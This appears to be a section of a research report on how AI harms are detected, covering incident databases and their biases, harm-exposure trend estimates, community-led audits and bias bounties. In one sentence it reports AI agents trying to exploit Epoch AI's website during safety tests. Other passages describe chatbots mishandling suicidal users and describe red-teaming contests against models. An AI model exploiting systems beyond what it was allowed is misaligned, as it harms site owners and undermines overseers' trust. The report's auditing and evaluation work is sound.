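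Insiders' warnings failed for much the same reason as victims' complaints. The people who received them did not want to act. Palmen's managers set her memo aside, and Taylor's department expanded the scheme. Outsiders could at least go to a court or a newspaper, whereas a public servant who did so would have risked her career. The royal commission recommended better internal channels for frontline staff, with managers obliged to review and answer what they hear. That would help with managers who are badly informed, but probably not with those who have a budget target to protect.

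Early warnings from insiders are also more visible in some cases than others. The Dutch and Australian warnings became known because official inquiries could demand documents, and the Australian commission received more than 958,000 of them. Outsiders can't see most companies' internal documents, so a lack of published memos doesn't show that nobody at a company foresaw a problem.

### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

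In all five cases, affected people or those acting for them played a large part in exposing the failure. These cases don't show that most failures come to light this way. A failure often becomes famous because a victim spoke up, so a collection of famous failures will include many that victims exposed, whatever the proportion among all failures.

Let *q* be the share of all failures that affected people notice first. Let *a* be the chance that such a failure becomes famous, and *b* the chance that a failure noticed first by someone else does. Then

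share of famous failures that affected people noticed first = *qa* ÷ (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

Suppose affected people are the first to notice only 10% of failures, and that one in ten of those failures becomes famous, compared with one in a hundred of the rest. Out of 1,000 failures, 19 would become famous, and affected people would have noticed 10 of those first. Judging by the famous cases alone, affected people would appear to be first more than half the time. These numbers are invented, but the share of other failures that becomes famous could well be very low, because faults that engineers find and fix quickly rarely make the news.

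Famous cases could instead understate how often affected people are first, because *a* may be the smaller number if most people who notice a failure are poor, frightened or unable to find a lawyer. Parks's and Oliver's cases might have remained unknown if Williams had not found a lawyer and a newspaper. Johnson and colleagues' 40 campaigns have the same limitation.

Outsiders found the biased health-risk score and the weak sepsis model by analysing data. The people harmed had no means of noticing, so neither case would have appeared on a list of failures that victims exposed. A larger collection of cases would help only if it included failures like these, as well as the ones that companies found and fixed without telling anyone.

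## What incident databases record and what they miss

Public databases of AI incidents hold thousands of entries, but nearly all come from the news, so the databases can be as unrepresentative as a list of five famous cases.

### How a news story becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database through a web form. The contributor enters the address and text of a published source, such as a news article or a court filing. An editor then checks that the source describes a specific event, that the AI system played a real part in the harm, and that the database doesn't already cover it. If the event is new, the editor gives it a number and writes a title and a summary of about 500 characters. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to word these cautiously, because the database records allegations without ruling on them.

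A harmed person can use the submission form only if something about the case is already public. Atherton and McGregor rank the sources that can support a new incident, with official documents at the top and first-hand social media posts at the bottom. Editors should rely on such a post only if there is no other direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it.

Organisations can publish their own evidence, so their incidents are easier to record than those of a person without a press office, such as a tenant locked out by a face scanner. In November 2026 the front page of the AI Incident Database featured a report by Epoch AI, a research organisation, about AI agents that had tried to exploit its website during another company's safety tests. It also featured a warning from the Medical Chamber of Slovenia about a doctored video in which a surgeon appeared to recommend a parasite remedy.

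The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of contributors. It gets its data from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day involve AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each article separately, and the group gets the most common label. Another model writes a summary and fills in details, such as the type of harm, from three of the articles.

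The OECD's AI incident monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as separate events. Four days is enough for a car crash, which most outlets cover at once, but a wrongful arrest like Angela Lipps's could easily become several entries because the police chief's apology, her lawsuit and the city's reply came out at different times.

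Under the OECD's published method, people harmed by AI cannot report incidents to its monitor themselves. The monitor includes their cases only if the press has covered them, although the standard of proof can be low once a story has appeared. In one entry, the OECD's model classified an account of job losses as an incident while describing the account as "unverified and anonymous". The OECD has said it is developing an open submission process and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

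The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository works more like the AI Incident Database. Members of the public can submit material, most of it from the news, for editors to review. It is unclear how many submissions come from harmed people. Sidhu and colleagues quote the repository's definition of an incident, which begins "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". By that definition, a harm that stays private is not an incident. It is also hard to identify a sudden event when an algorithm underpays thousands of benefit claimants by a small amount each month.

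The AI Incident Tracker, run by researchers at MIT, uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports, for example by type of risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers, since the tracker does not rely on people to check the labels. The tracker collects no incidents of its own. New ones have to be reported through the AI Incident Database's form, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* links to. An increase in the tracker can't confirm an increase in the database, because both come from the same reports.

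### Who files the reports

Mengesha and colleagues report that in spring 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones.

The AI Incident Database's leaderboard credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 reports, about 57% of all submissions, and with 902 of the 1,460 new incidents, about 62%. The next named person on the list, Khoa Lam, has 417 reports and has also worked for the database as an editor.

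Anonymous reports made up only 16% of submissions, and harmed people may not have sent all of them. Some named contributors may also have been victims, but Richards and colleagues found that most contributors had submitted a single report and that the most prolific were current or former editors.

The database holds many accounts about victims, but probably few that victims wrote themselves. Typically, a victim talks to a journalist, a contributor submits the article, and an editor reduces it to a paragraph. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to leave out a private person's name when it adds nothing, and to write something like "elderly scam victims" instead. This sensibly protects people, and readers can still find what the victim said in the full article, which stays attached. But because the database works as an archive of journalism and public documents, people whom no journalist has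 interviewed will rarely appear in it.

Relying so heavily on one editor also affects the numbers. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and work backwards to older stories. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search was still useful because it found stories that foreign media had covered little or not at all, and it suggests that many incidents are missing from countries where nobody has searched as carefully.

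Both collections have kept growing. By mid-November 2026 the AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1,828, although it probably holds slightly fewer incidents because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates. The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the spring, and the combined total had reached about 18,100 by early October. Given how the AI Incident Database works, new entries could slow because its lead editor was away for a long time, and readers could mistake this for an improvement in AI safety.

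### Who is harmed in the recorded incidents

Richards and colleagues identified who was harmed in the 962 incidents in their March 2025 copy of the AI Incident Database. They read each incident's description and its tags for harmed parties, and developed eight categories as they read. Two of them labelled the incidents and checked each other's work. They recorded harm to the public in 39% of incidents, to users in 35% and to vulnerable people in 34%. These figures overlap because one incident can harm several groups and one person can belong to more than one group.

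"The public" here means only victims of scams and people harmed during parts of ordinary life that they can't opt out of, such as walking down a street, visiting a hospital or applying to a government office. "Vulnerable" people are those harmed because of a protected characteristic or a disadvantage such as poverty. A pupil harmed at school counts as vulnerable because she is a child and as a member of the public because she has to go to school.

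Job applicants belong to a separate category, "participants", meaning people who have to deal with an AI system to do something else. Celebrities whose faces appear in deepfakes, employees, organisations and nature each have their own category too. The 39% is therefore not the share of incidents that harmed non-users.

If users appeared in 35% of incidents, the other 65% harmed only people, organisations or things not labelled as users. A few of these may have been users in this report's sense, such as an employee hurt by a machine she was operating. Even so, most incidents in the database seem to have harmed non-users, who probably file few of the reports themselves.

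These percentages describe the database, not AI harm in general. Seven of the incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect that the focus on policing partly reflects what a small team of editors chose to submit. The choice of categories also affects the percentages. Because scam victims count as members of the public, a run of news stories about deepfake scams would raise the public's share even if nothing else had changed.

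Each incident also counts once, however many people it harmed. Incident 1585, in which automated moderation on the chat service Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, counts the same as Incident 1567, in which a delivery robot crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago.

### What the news leaves out

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident is most likely to enter a database if it is sudden, dramatic and new, AI is clearly to blame, and the victim speaks English, has money and is willing to talk. A fatal driverless car crash is a good example, especially if a regulator investigates. Biased algorithms have a moderate chance of being recorded if somebody sues or an academic survey finds them. Slow harms to poor or remote people are the least likely to be recorded, particularly where no regulator is watching and the company has reasons to keep quiet.

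Several of these biases often affect the same person, as with the imagined borrowers whom a credit model penalised for their postcode. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the database may underrepresent harms that occur inside private organisations or look like ordinary administration.

The 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 fit this description. Atherton sorted them into ten groups. Scams and impersonation accounted for 27 and political influence operations for 25. Only 8 fell under public-sector power and civil rights, and 5 under employment, pricing and other economic harms. Most decisions about policing, benefits, jobs and rents would presumably fall into these last two groups. The small numbers don't show that such decisions do less harm. Reporters can easily find political deepfakes because the people who make them want an audience, but usually only the recipient sees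 a letter refusing a benefit.

Records for recent years also remain incomplete for a long time. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams on the Maryland warrants in 2021, but her case entered the database only in 2026, so earlier counts of that year's wrongful arrests would have missed it.

Press coverage of a harm can change even when the harm itself does not. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a paper based on the OECD's monitor, sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some have received a smaller share of it over time. That could mean that those harms became less common, or that the press lost interest in them. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. If the press writes more about AI in general, the number of recorded incidents can rise without AI becoming more dangerous.

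The database does include some findings by researchers, such as those on Epic's sepsis model (Incident 123). Aggregate studies normally count only as "issues", but editors may depart from this default.

### Counting chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' search for cases in which chatbots mishandled suicidal thoughts or self-harm shows how misleading a count can be. They had a language model read the AI Incident Database's entries, pick out the matches, and estimate the lowest and highest number of harms each described.

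The model found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Each 2024 entry described one person's suicide. For 2025, six entries described individual cases, and three described safety tests in which chatbots had given bad replies. The other three each covered many conversations or chatbots. One reported an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. Another assessed chatbot characters, on several platforms, that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms.

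Those two composite stories account for almost all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms the model estimated for 2025. OpenAI's statement was about distressed users, not bad replies, so it arguably should not have added anything to the total. The model's choices of matching entries agreed with those of human assessors about as well as the assessors agreed with each other, but the researchers did not report a similar check on its harm counts.

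They also searched the OECD's monitor, with these results:

| What one counts | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database: individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AI Incident Database: estimated harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 | nearly 10 times |
| OECD monitor: individual cases, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

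Someone could truthfully quote the third row to alarm the public, or reassure it by pointing out that the OECD's 77 entries came down to three cases. The composite stories can still be useful, because a statement about thousands of users may reveal more about the scale of a problem than six individual tragedies do. But adding composite stories to individual cases gives a number that means very little. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the field has not settled how to count incidents when one model harms many people or when the same failure keeps recurring.

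### Separating harm from exposure

Better counting would not be enough, because a raw count combines three different quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure means the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations with a chatbot or miles driven by a car. If people have twice as many conversations with chatbots, and journalists become twice as likely to report a bad one, the number of recorded incidents will quadruple, even though each conversation is as risky as before.

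As a remedy, Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and comparing how fast each has grown. They begin with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm, and over what period. To answer it, they use official data if there is any, otherwise a combination of partial sources, and failing that, experts' judgement. They give no answer if the top of the experts' plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom.

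Incident databases play only a small part in measuring the harm AI causes. They give a minimum count, since the true number of harms can't be lower than the number recorded. Comparing two periods also reduces the effect of some biases. For example, a source that misses nine in ten harms in both periods will still show the right trend. But the share it misses has to stay about the same, which is doubtful for news coverage of a subject as fashionable as AI.

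The two trends together place a problem in one of four categories:

| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protection for those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue the current approach |

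If the evidence is too weak, or a trend is too close to flat, the researchers call the problem unclassifiable.

For the chatbot example, they first estimated how many people in the United States used any chatbot in a given week. That number rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these people had a conversation about suicide or self-harm each week, the figure OpenAI gave for ChatGPT. This gave an estimate of about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

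They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate that 60% of these conversations went badly until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. On these assumptions, about 2.4 million conversations went badly in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of relevant conversations tripled while the number that went badly grew by a factor of 1.7, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%.

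The researchers therefore classified the problem as mitigating. They also ran a simulation that allowed the harm estimates to be wrong by a factor of about two and the exposure estimates by a factor of about 1.5. It gave a 58.6% chance that the problem was mitigating, 31.6% that it was unclassifiable and 9.8% that it was escalating.

"Mitigating" is a poor label for 2025, when the average conversation became safer but the estimated number of bad conversations rose by 1.6 million. Mengesha and colleagues say that readers should always look at the category alongside the underlying estimates.

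The result also depends heavily on OpenAI. The paper holds the 0.15% constant, so the rise in exposure reflects only the growth in chatbot use. The fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models on especially difficult conversations, and the paper has to assume that every other chatbot improved at the same rate. It acknowledges that this may be wrong for services such as Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and tend to agree with the user. These services are popular with teenagers, and most of the well-known suicides that people have linked to chatbots were of teenagers. The incident databases hold too few matching entries to check the result independently.

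The method works much better where the law requires companies to report incidents, as American regulators have done for certain crashes involving automated cars since 2021. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of them about damage to property. They estimated that automated cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reports nearly doubled, but fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The simulation gave a 91% chance that this problem was being mitigated. These rates are uncertain because the mileage was pieced together from a trade association's figures and Waymo's announcements, and some crashes may appear more than once.

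Few other AI harms have data this good. The researchers could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks often go unreported. For systems that make decisions about non-users, exposure is usually the missing number. A lender knows how many applicants its model scored last year, and a police force could count its face searches, but outsiders rarely have either figure.

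## Community-led audits and bias bounties

When an operator keeps its figures private, outsiders can sometimes collect their own. In a community-led audit, the people a system affects help choose what to test, gather the data or run the test. A bias bounty rewards outsiders for showing that a system treats some group worse. Experts often find many of the failures, and they win most of the bounties, even though both methods seem open to anyone.

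### How delivery workers audited their own pay

Shipt, an American grocery delivery company that the retailer Target bought in 2017, used to pay its workers by a simple formula:

pay for an order = $5 + 7.5% of the order's value

Under Shipt's old pay formula, a worker who delivered $50 of groceries earned $8.75, plus any tip. In spring 2020 the company began testing a new algorithm that took account of factors such as mileage and time spent in the shop. Shipt said this would be fairer but did not publish the formula. In Vice's *Target's delivery app workers to be paid by a blackbox algorithm nationwide*, a worker who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation said her average earnings per order had fallen by 15% since the change reached Birmingham, Alabama, that July.

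She could not easily prove that the algorithm was responsible, because her pay would have varied with her orders anyway. So the nonprofit Coworker.org and workers organising a campaign asked other workers for screenshots of their pay histories and typed the orders into a spreadsheet. They could tell which algorithm had set each payment by checking it against the old formula, which was public.

Two MIT researchers joined after this work had begun. In *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) describe building a chatbot that read the screenshots automatically. Workers sent their screenshots by text message, which the organisers preferred to a website because many workers had no desktop computer. The chatbot replied with what they would have earned under the old formula. The researchers and organisers chose the audit's questions together, and between meetings the organisers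 asked workers what worried them.

By October the chatbot had received 5,684 orders from 201 workers. The researchers excluded workers who had sent fewer than ten orders, and orders the software had probably misread, such as a $16 payment recorded as $6. This left 5,271 orders from 140 workers. For every order the new algorithm had priced, they calculated what the worker would have been paid under the old formula. One worker, for example, received $14.00 for an order worth $187.55, instead of the $19.07 the old formula would have given.

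On average, workers earned $0.57 more per order under Shipt's new algorithm. But 41% earned less, and half of that group lost at least 10%. The same people tended to lose week after week. Reporting only the average change in pay would have hidden these losses.

Shipt's communications chief replied that the new model better reflected the effort each order took, according to MIT Media Lab's *Shipt's effort-based model is cutting pay for 40% of workers, study shows*. This could be true without contradicting the audit. The workers' data could show who had lost money but not why, because losses did not follow state lines and the screenshots recorded little else that might explain them.

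Comparing each payment with what the old formula would have paid for the same order is a strong method, because differences between workers or orders cannot explain the result. The 41% figure is less reliable as an estimate for Shipt's whole workforce of about 200,000. Organisers recruited participants through online forums and word of mouth, and workers who suspected a pay cut probably had more reason to take part.

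Affected workers did most of the detection in this case. They used Shipt's app but had not chosen its pay algorithm and did not operate it. They noticed the change and devised the comparison before any researcher arrived. But Calacci and Pentland say that no workers' group had used the chatbot without researchers' help, and they call this dependence a major weakness. The comparison also depended on the old formula being public. If Shipt replaced its secret formula with another secret one, workers could not calculate what they would have earned under the earlier one.

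### Audits of systems that people cannot see

Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, has worked with groups who could see much less than Shipt's workers, who could at least see their pay. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, divides Eticas's method into nine steps. The auditors and the community first choose a system, study how people experience it, and list everyone involved. They then check what data they can lawfully obtain, find allies, and design the test. Finally, they collect the data, analyse it, and publish the results with recommendations. Galdon-Clavell founded Eticas, and her co-authors work for its foundation or sit on its board, so the paper is not an independent assessment of the method.

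One Eticas audit examined RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Very little data about it was public. Irídia, a group that defends prisoners' rights, helped Eticas find people to interview, win their trust and conduct the interviews. The auditors also tested RisCanvi's predictions statistically, using substitute data.

The interviews showed that the prisoners whose lives RisCanvi affected were the least aware of it. Prison staff supplied information to the system but told the auditors they did not know how it worked and did not feel able to contradict its risk ratings. A prisoner who has never heard of RisCanvi cannot propose an audit of it, so someone else has to decide what the audit should examine. The prisoner can then describe what happened to him.

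Another audit, by Eticas, tested whether the insurer Zurich's Azul system discriminated against people with Down syndrome. Azul examined customers' faces through a webcam to estimate their age, their body mass index and whether they smoked, and used these estimates to quote a price for life insurance. Cedown Jerez, an organisation that supports people with Down syndrome, recruited participants who agreed to donate their data, which would have been much harder for strangers to do. But supplying test data is a smaller role than the Shipt workers had, and it is a stretch to say that the participants led the audit.

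In January 2025 Eticas was still auditing ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Bolt to find out whether their algorithms gave Roma neighbourhoods in Spain higher prices or worse service. These algorithms respond to past journeys in very small areas, so they could disadvantage a poor settlement without anyone intending it. Someone waiting there for a car doesn't know how long people wait in other parts of town.

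To make that comparison, the auditors needed to know where the settlements were. Official records did not show this, partly because many Roma people live in temporary homes and distrust the census. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which has worked with Roma communities for many years, had compiled its own data and shared it. Without that data, the auditors could not have looked for a difference in service, which the residents could not have measured by themselves.

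People who work with an affected group can sometimes find a hidden fault without a statistical test. In *AI Failure Cards*, Tang, Zhi and colleagues (2024) studied an algorithm that a US county uses to decide which homeless people get housing first. It predicts whether someone who stays homeless for the next year will visit an emergency room more than four times, enter a psychiatric hospital at public expense, or go to jail. Two local service providers, who became co-authors of the study, used their contacts to collect 45 cases in which they believed the algorithm had harmed someone.

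One recurring problem was that the algorithm predicted the wrong thing. For instance, a woman who badly needs housing but stays away from hospitals and the police might get a low score. The health-risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined had a similar fault, but the patients could not see it. The service providers knew many homeless people and could see whom the housing algorithm had passed over. The 45 cases cannot show how often this happens. Tang and colleagues used them to design workshops in which homeless people and others discussed the algorithm's failures.

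### A half-hour audit for people without technical training

Affected people could do more of the auditing themselves if software handled the statistics. Lam, Gordon and colleagues built such a tool, IndieLabel (*End-User Audits*, 2022), and tried it on Perspective API, which scores how "toxic" a text is. Newspapers such as the *New York Times* and *El País* use Perspective to flag or reject readers' comments, and a reader whose comment is rejected may never learn that Perspective scored it.

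An audit of a system like this normally requires someone to label thousands of comments, but IndieLabel requires only about 20. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), the person rates these on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the borderline.

The tool then predicts how the same person would rate the rest by finding people with similar tastes, much as a film website recommends films. Perspective's training data includes many individuals' ratings of the same comments. If someone's first 20 answers resemble those of certain raters, the tool predicts that she would mostly agree with them about other comments too. This takes about 30 seconds. She can then pick a topic, see where Perspective's scores differ from her predicted ratings, and put the worst examples into a report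 for the developer.

Seventeen people without technical training tested Perspective, drawing on their own lives and those of people around them. They found problems that experts had already reported, as well as some that had received less attention. For example, Perspective often missed veiled hate and flagged slurs reclaimed by the groups they targeted. Participants also found that it was too quick to flag discussion of sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault.

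This is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen the system, recruited the participants and supplied the data. The tool also treats one person's opinion as the right answer, and estimates most of that opinion from 20 ratings. Participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer meant it as an insult, while others thought nobody should use it. A developer who received both reports would still have to decide which to follow.

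Lam thinks that people could audit a company's system for rating job applicants in a similar way. They could do this without the company's cooperation, but somebody would first have to obtain suitable data. That would be harder than finding public comments, because job applications are private and the employer holds them.

### Cost, data and legal risk

Community-led audits take a lot of unpaid or poorly funded work. Before the chatbot existed, organisers spent hours typing in Shipt workers' orders, because many workers had completed hundreds. Building the chatbot and analysing its data took a skilled programmer months. Even a single case can require expertise. When Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps platform workers in Europe, challenged Uber's decision to deactivate one driver, it had to match records of his location with the activity on his phone.

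The group had obtained the location data through a legal request. EU data protection law lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and members of a community can pool what they receive. This right is especially useful to non-users because they do not need to have an account or to have chosen the system. A rejected job applicant can use it if she knows which organisation to ask.

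Companies do not always comply fully. In 2021, in a case involving Worker Info Exchange, a court ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to share workers' data and explain some of their automated decisions. Uber still said that privacy concerns might prevent it from giving drivers their full location histories. Calacci and Pentland also point out that a company's records contain only what the company chose to measure. Workers who want to know about something else have to collect the data themselves.

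Some ways of collecting data carry legal risks. Eticas's list of methods includes creating fake accounts to see how a system treats different kinds of people, and using software to copy results from a website. Many websites forbid both in their terms of use. This is one reason Eticas checks what it can legally do before designing an audit.

An audit can also expose the people it is meant to help. Screenshots of pay could reveal a Shipt worker's whole income if she had no other job, and workers already feared retaliation for talking to the press. Calacci and Pentland limited access to the full data. Eticas tells auditors to get written consent, replace names with pseudonyms and take special care with information about health or ethnicity. An organisation with lawyers and secure computers can take these precautions much more easily than a few workers with a spreadsheet.

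### How Twitter came to offer a bounty

A bias bounty reduces some of these difficulties because the company agrees to the test and may provide the system. Twitter ran the first one in 2021, after users found a fault in how the site cropped pictures. The cropping algorithm predicted which part people would look at first and trimmed the preview to show that part.

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that Twitter's image-cropping algorithm had favoured his face over that of a Black colleague, who did not report the problem himself. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) describes how the thread spread over a weekend, as users posted pictures of people of different races, genders and ages to test whose faces the algorithm would favour. Shen and colleagues studied this kind of everyday auditing.

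Twitter then ran its own tests and confirmed that the algorithm was more likely to favour white people over Black people, according to Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination*. The company let users crop their own pictures instead. Rumman Chowdhury, who led its AI ethics team, wrote that cropping was "a decision best made by people". Before the bounty began, users had noticed the failure and shown that it affected more than one picture, and the company had measured it.

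*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes the rules of Twitter's bias bounty. Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a website where companies pay people to find security flaws, could enter. Entrants received the cropping model, its code and Twitter's own study, and had one week to find a harm that the study had not covered. They had to submit a written explanation and code that would let the judges reproduce the result.

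Four judges scored the entries. They gave more points for harms from ordinary pictures than for harms that required someone to doctor a picture. They also gave more points for harms that denigrated people, stereotyped them or left them out than for harms to their reputation or finances. They then increased the score according to several other criteria, including the harm's severity and the number of users affected.

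Bogdan Kulynych, a computer science PhD student, won the first prize of $3,500. His entry showed that the crop was more likely to cut out faces that departed from certain standards of beauty, according to *Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms*. He thought future entrants would need more time to do a good job. But he welcomed the speed of bounties because harmful software "would not sit there for years" while researchers collected rigorous proof, according to Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms*.

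The other four winners were an AI company, a machine-learning engineer, an electrical engineer who also researched human rights, and an anonymous entrant. The organisers said that some participants had no expertise in machine learning. Tech Brew (2021) reported that it was still unclear whether members of affected communities had taken part. About 25 entrants won nothing. Twitter, now called X, has not held another public bias bounty.

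### The Algorithmic Justice League's criticisms

A few months after the contest, the Algorithmic Justice League published *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms*, a report on whether bounties could work for this kind of harm. Kenway, François and colleagues interviewed people who run security bounties and examined Twitter's contest closely. They saw potential in it, but objected that the users who had first raised the problem received no reward or recognition. Twitter also did not publish the winners' scores, so other organisations could not see how the scoring worked in practice.

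Their most important objection was to awarding points for the number of users affected. If one entrant finds a fault that affects all women and another finds an equally severe fault that affects only trans people, the first will score higher, which gives entrants a reason to ignore small groups. A company's own tests may also overlook these groups, because they make up so little of its data.

Twitter's cropping algorithm was easy to open to outside testing because its harms were already public and Twitter had partly stopped using it before the contest began. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch complained that Twitter kept its more important algorithms closed, such as those that ordered the timeline and targeted advertisements.

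Kenway and colleagues reached five general findings:

- Companies had begun to extend bounties beyond security. Rockstar Games, for example, offered rewards for errors in its system for catching cheats. But nobody had established good practice.
- A bounty is only one part of making a system safe. An organisation also needs staff and procedures to assess the reports and act on them.
- People who look for algorithmic harms need shared tools and training, and these should not be only for computer scientists.
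- Bounty hunters often work for uncertain pay or none. Organisers would have to make a serious effort to recruit a wider range of people and pay them fairly.
- The platforms that run bounties depend on the companies whose systems people are testing, and those companies can usually stop a finding from becoming public. Outside researchers need more protection.

### Who enters and who wins

Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024 and found five programmes, all in the United States. They searched only in English, so they may have missed others.

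| Programme | Year | What entrants received | Prize money | Known winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | The cropping model and its code | $7,000 | Mostly people with technical backgrounds |
| Bias Buccaneers | 2022 | 15,000 artificial faces | $16,000 | Not known |
| US Department of Defense | 2024 | A chatbot to question | $24,000 | A security professional came first |
| Bugcrowd | 2024 | Depends on the customer | Depends on the bias | Open only to selected researchers |
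| Humane Intelligence | 2024 | Data for each of three contests | About $10,000 per contest | Mostly engineers and data specialists |

Some bias bounties did not ask people to find bias in a system in use. Bias Buccaneers, founded by members of Twitter's team, asked entrants to build a model that labelled artificial faces by skin tone, age group and apparent gender. One of Humane Intelligence's contests was about choosing tree-planting sites in India. Twitter was the only company to have offered a bias bounty on its own system, although the research firm Forrester had predicted that many large companies would do so in 2022.

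The Defense Department's contest required no programming and was open to anyone in the United States. Entrants questioned a language model through a chat window and looked for discrimination relevant to the armed forces. Keith Hoodlet, the winner, found that the model's answers discriminated against pregnant women and tended to portray senior officers as men. A pregnant soldier could have found the first problem the same way, but she would have had to hear about the contest and perhaps to believe that someone without a technical background could win.

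Money could help attract people from affected communities, but only if organisers also look for them. Humane Intelligence made some of its contests easier for beginners by asking them to write prompts and leaving model-building to more advanced entrants, but the winners still came mainly from technical fields.

Kucenko and colleagues describe a workshop on bias bounties with queer participants. The participants noted that someone who wants to show that a system harms gay or trans people may have to reveal that they are gay or trans, or spend hours reading abuse. The workshop's organisers argued that communities should own the bounties, because a company that runs its own has a conflict of interest.

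### A bounty that repairs the model

Twitter's judges had to read each entry and decide how bad the harm was. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a procedure that needs no judges. An entrant submits a description of a group for which the existing model performs badly, together with a new model that performs better for that group.

The second requirement, though it may seem harsh, guards against faulting a model for performing badly on cases that are simply hard. No face recognition system does well when a scarf covers most of the face, for example. A better model proves that improvement is possible.

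The organiser tests the new model on held-out data, which the entrant has not seen. Otherwise an entrant could search the available data for a few cases where the new model happened to be right. If the improvement holds up, the system starts using the new model for people in the group and keeps the old model for everyone else. Let *μ* be the group's share of all cases, and Δ the fall in the error rate within the group. Then

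fall in the overall error rate = *μ* × Δ

Suppose a lender's model wrongly predicts repayment for 10% of past borrowers. Borrowers with several part-time jobs make up 5% of the total, and the model is wrong about 30% of them. An entrant submits a model that is wrong about only 18% of them. The group's error rate falls by 12 percentage points, and the overall rate falls by 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 points, to 9.4%.

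People outside the group are unaffected because the old model still handles their cases. But groups can overlap, so a later improvement for one group could worsen results for an earlier one. If that happens, the procedure returns the earlier group to a version of the model that served it better.

Globus-Harris and colleagues also suggest paying entrants in proportion to *μ* × Δ, which lets the organiser calculate the maximum cost in advance. If the lender pays $1,000 for each percentage point, the entrant above earns $600. Errors cannot fall below zero, so the lender will never pay more than about $10,000 in total. But this rule has the same drawback as Twitter's scoring, because an equally large improvement for a group one-tenth the size would earn only $60.

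The researchers tried the procedure with 83 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania, who worked in 36 teams. Kucenko and colleagues report that those who combined their own study of the data with automated searches did better than those who relied on automation alone. This is some evidence that human judgement helps, but the students were not people the model had harmed.

The procedure's greatest limitation is that it can find only errors that show up in the organiser's data. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot correct a model whose developer sampled a group badly or failed to record the right facts about its members. A lender's data, for example, cannot show which rejected applicants would have repaid. The procedure would probably also have missed the bias in the health-risk score if the held-out data had recorded only costs.

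Affected people could still contribute by suggesting groups to check. A borrower with three part-time jobs may suspect that lenders misjudge people like her, even if she cannot build a model. The proposed procedure would pay her nothing unless she teamed up with someone who could build one.

### What developers accept in 2026

A bounty pays people for reporting particular kinds of problem, whereas flaw disclosure is a set procedure for reporting a defect and getting a response, with or without a reward. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a procedure for general-purpose AI. Researchers would use standard report forms and follow agreed rules, while developers would accept reports of a broad range of flaws and promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith. There would also be a shared system for passing reports on, because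 the same flaw often affects several companies' models.

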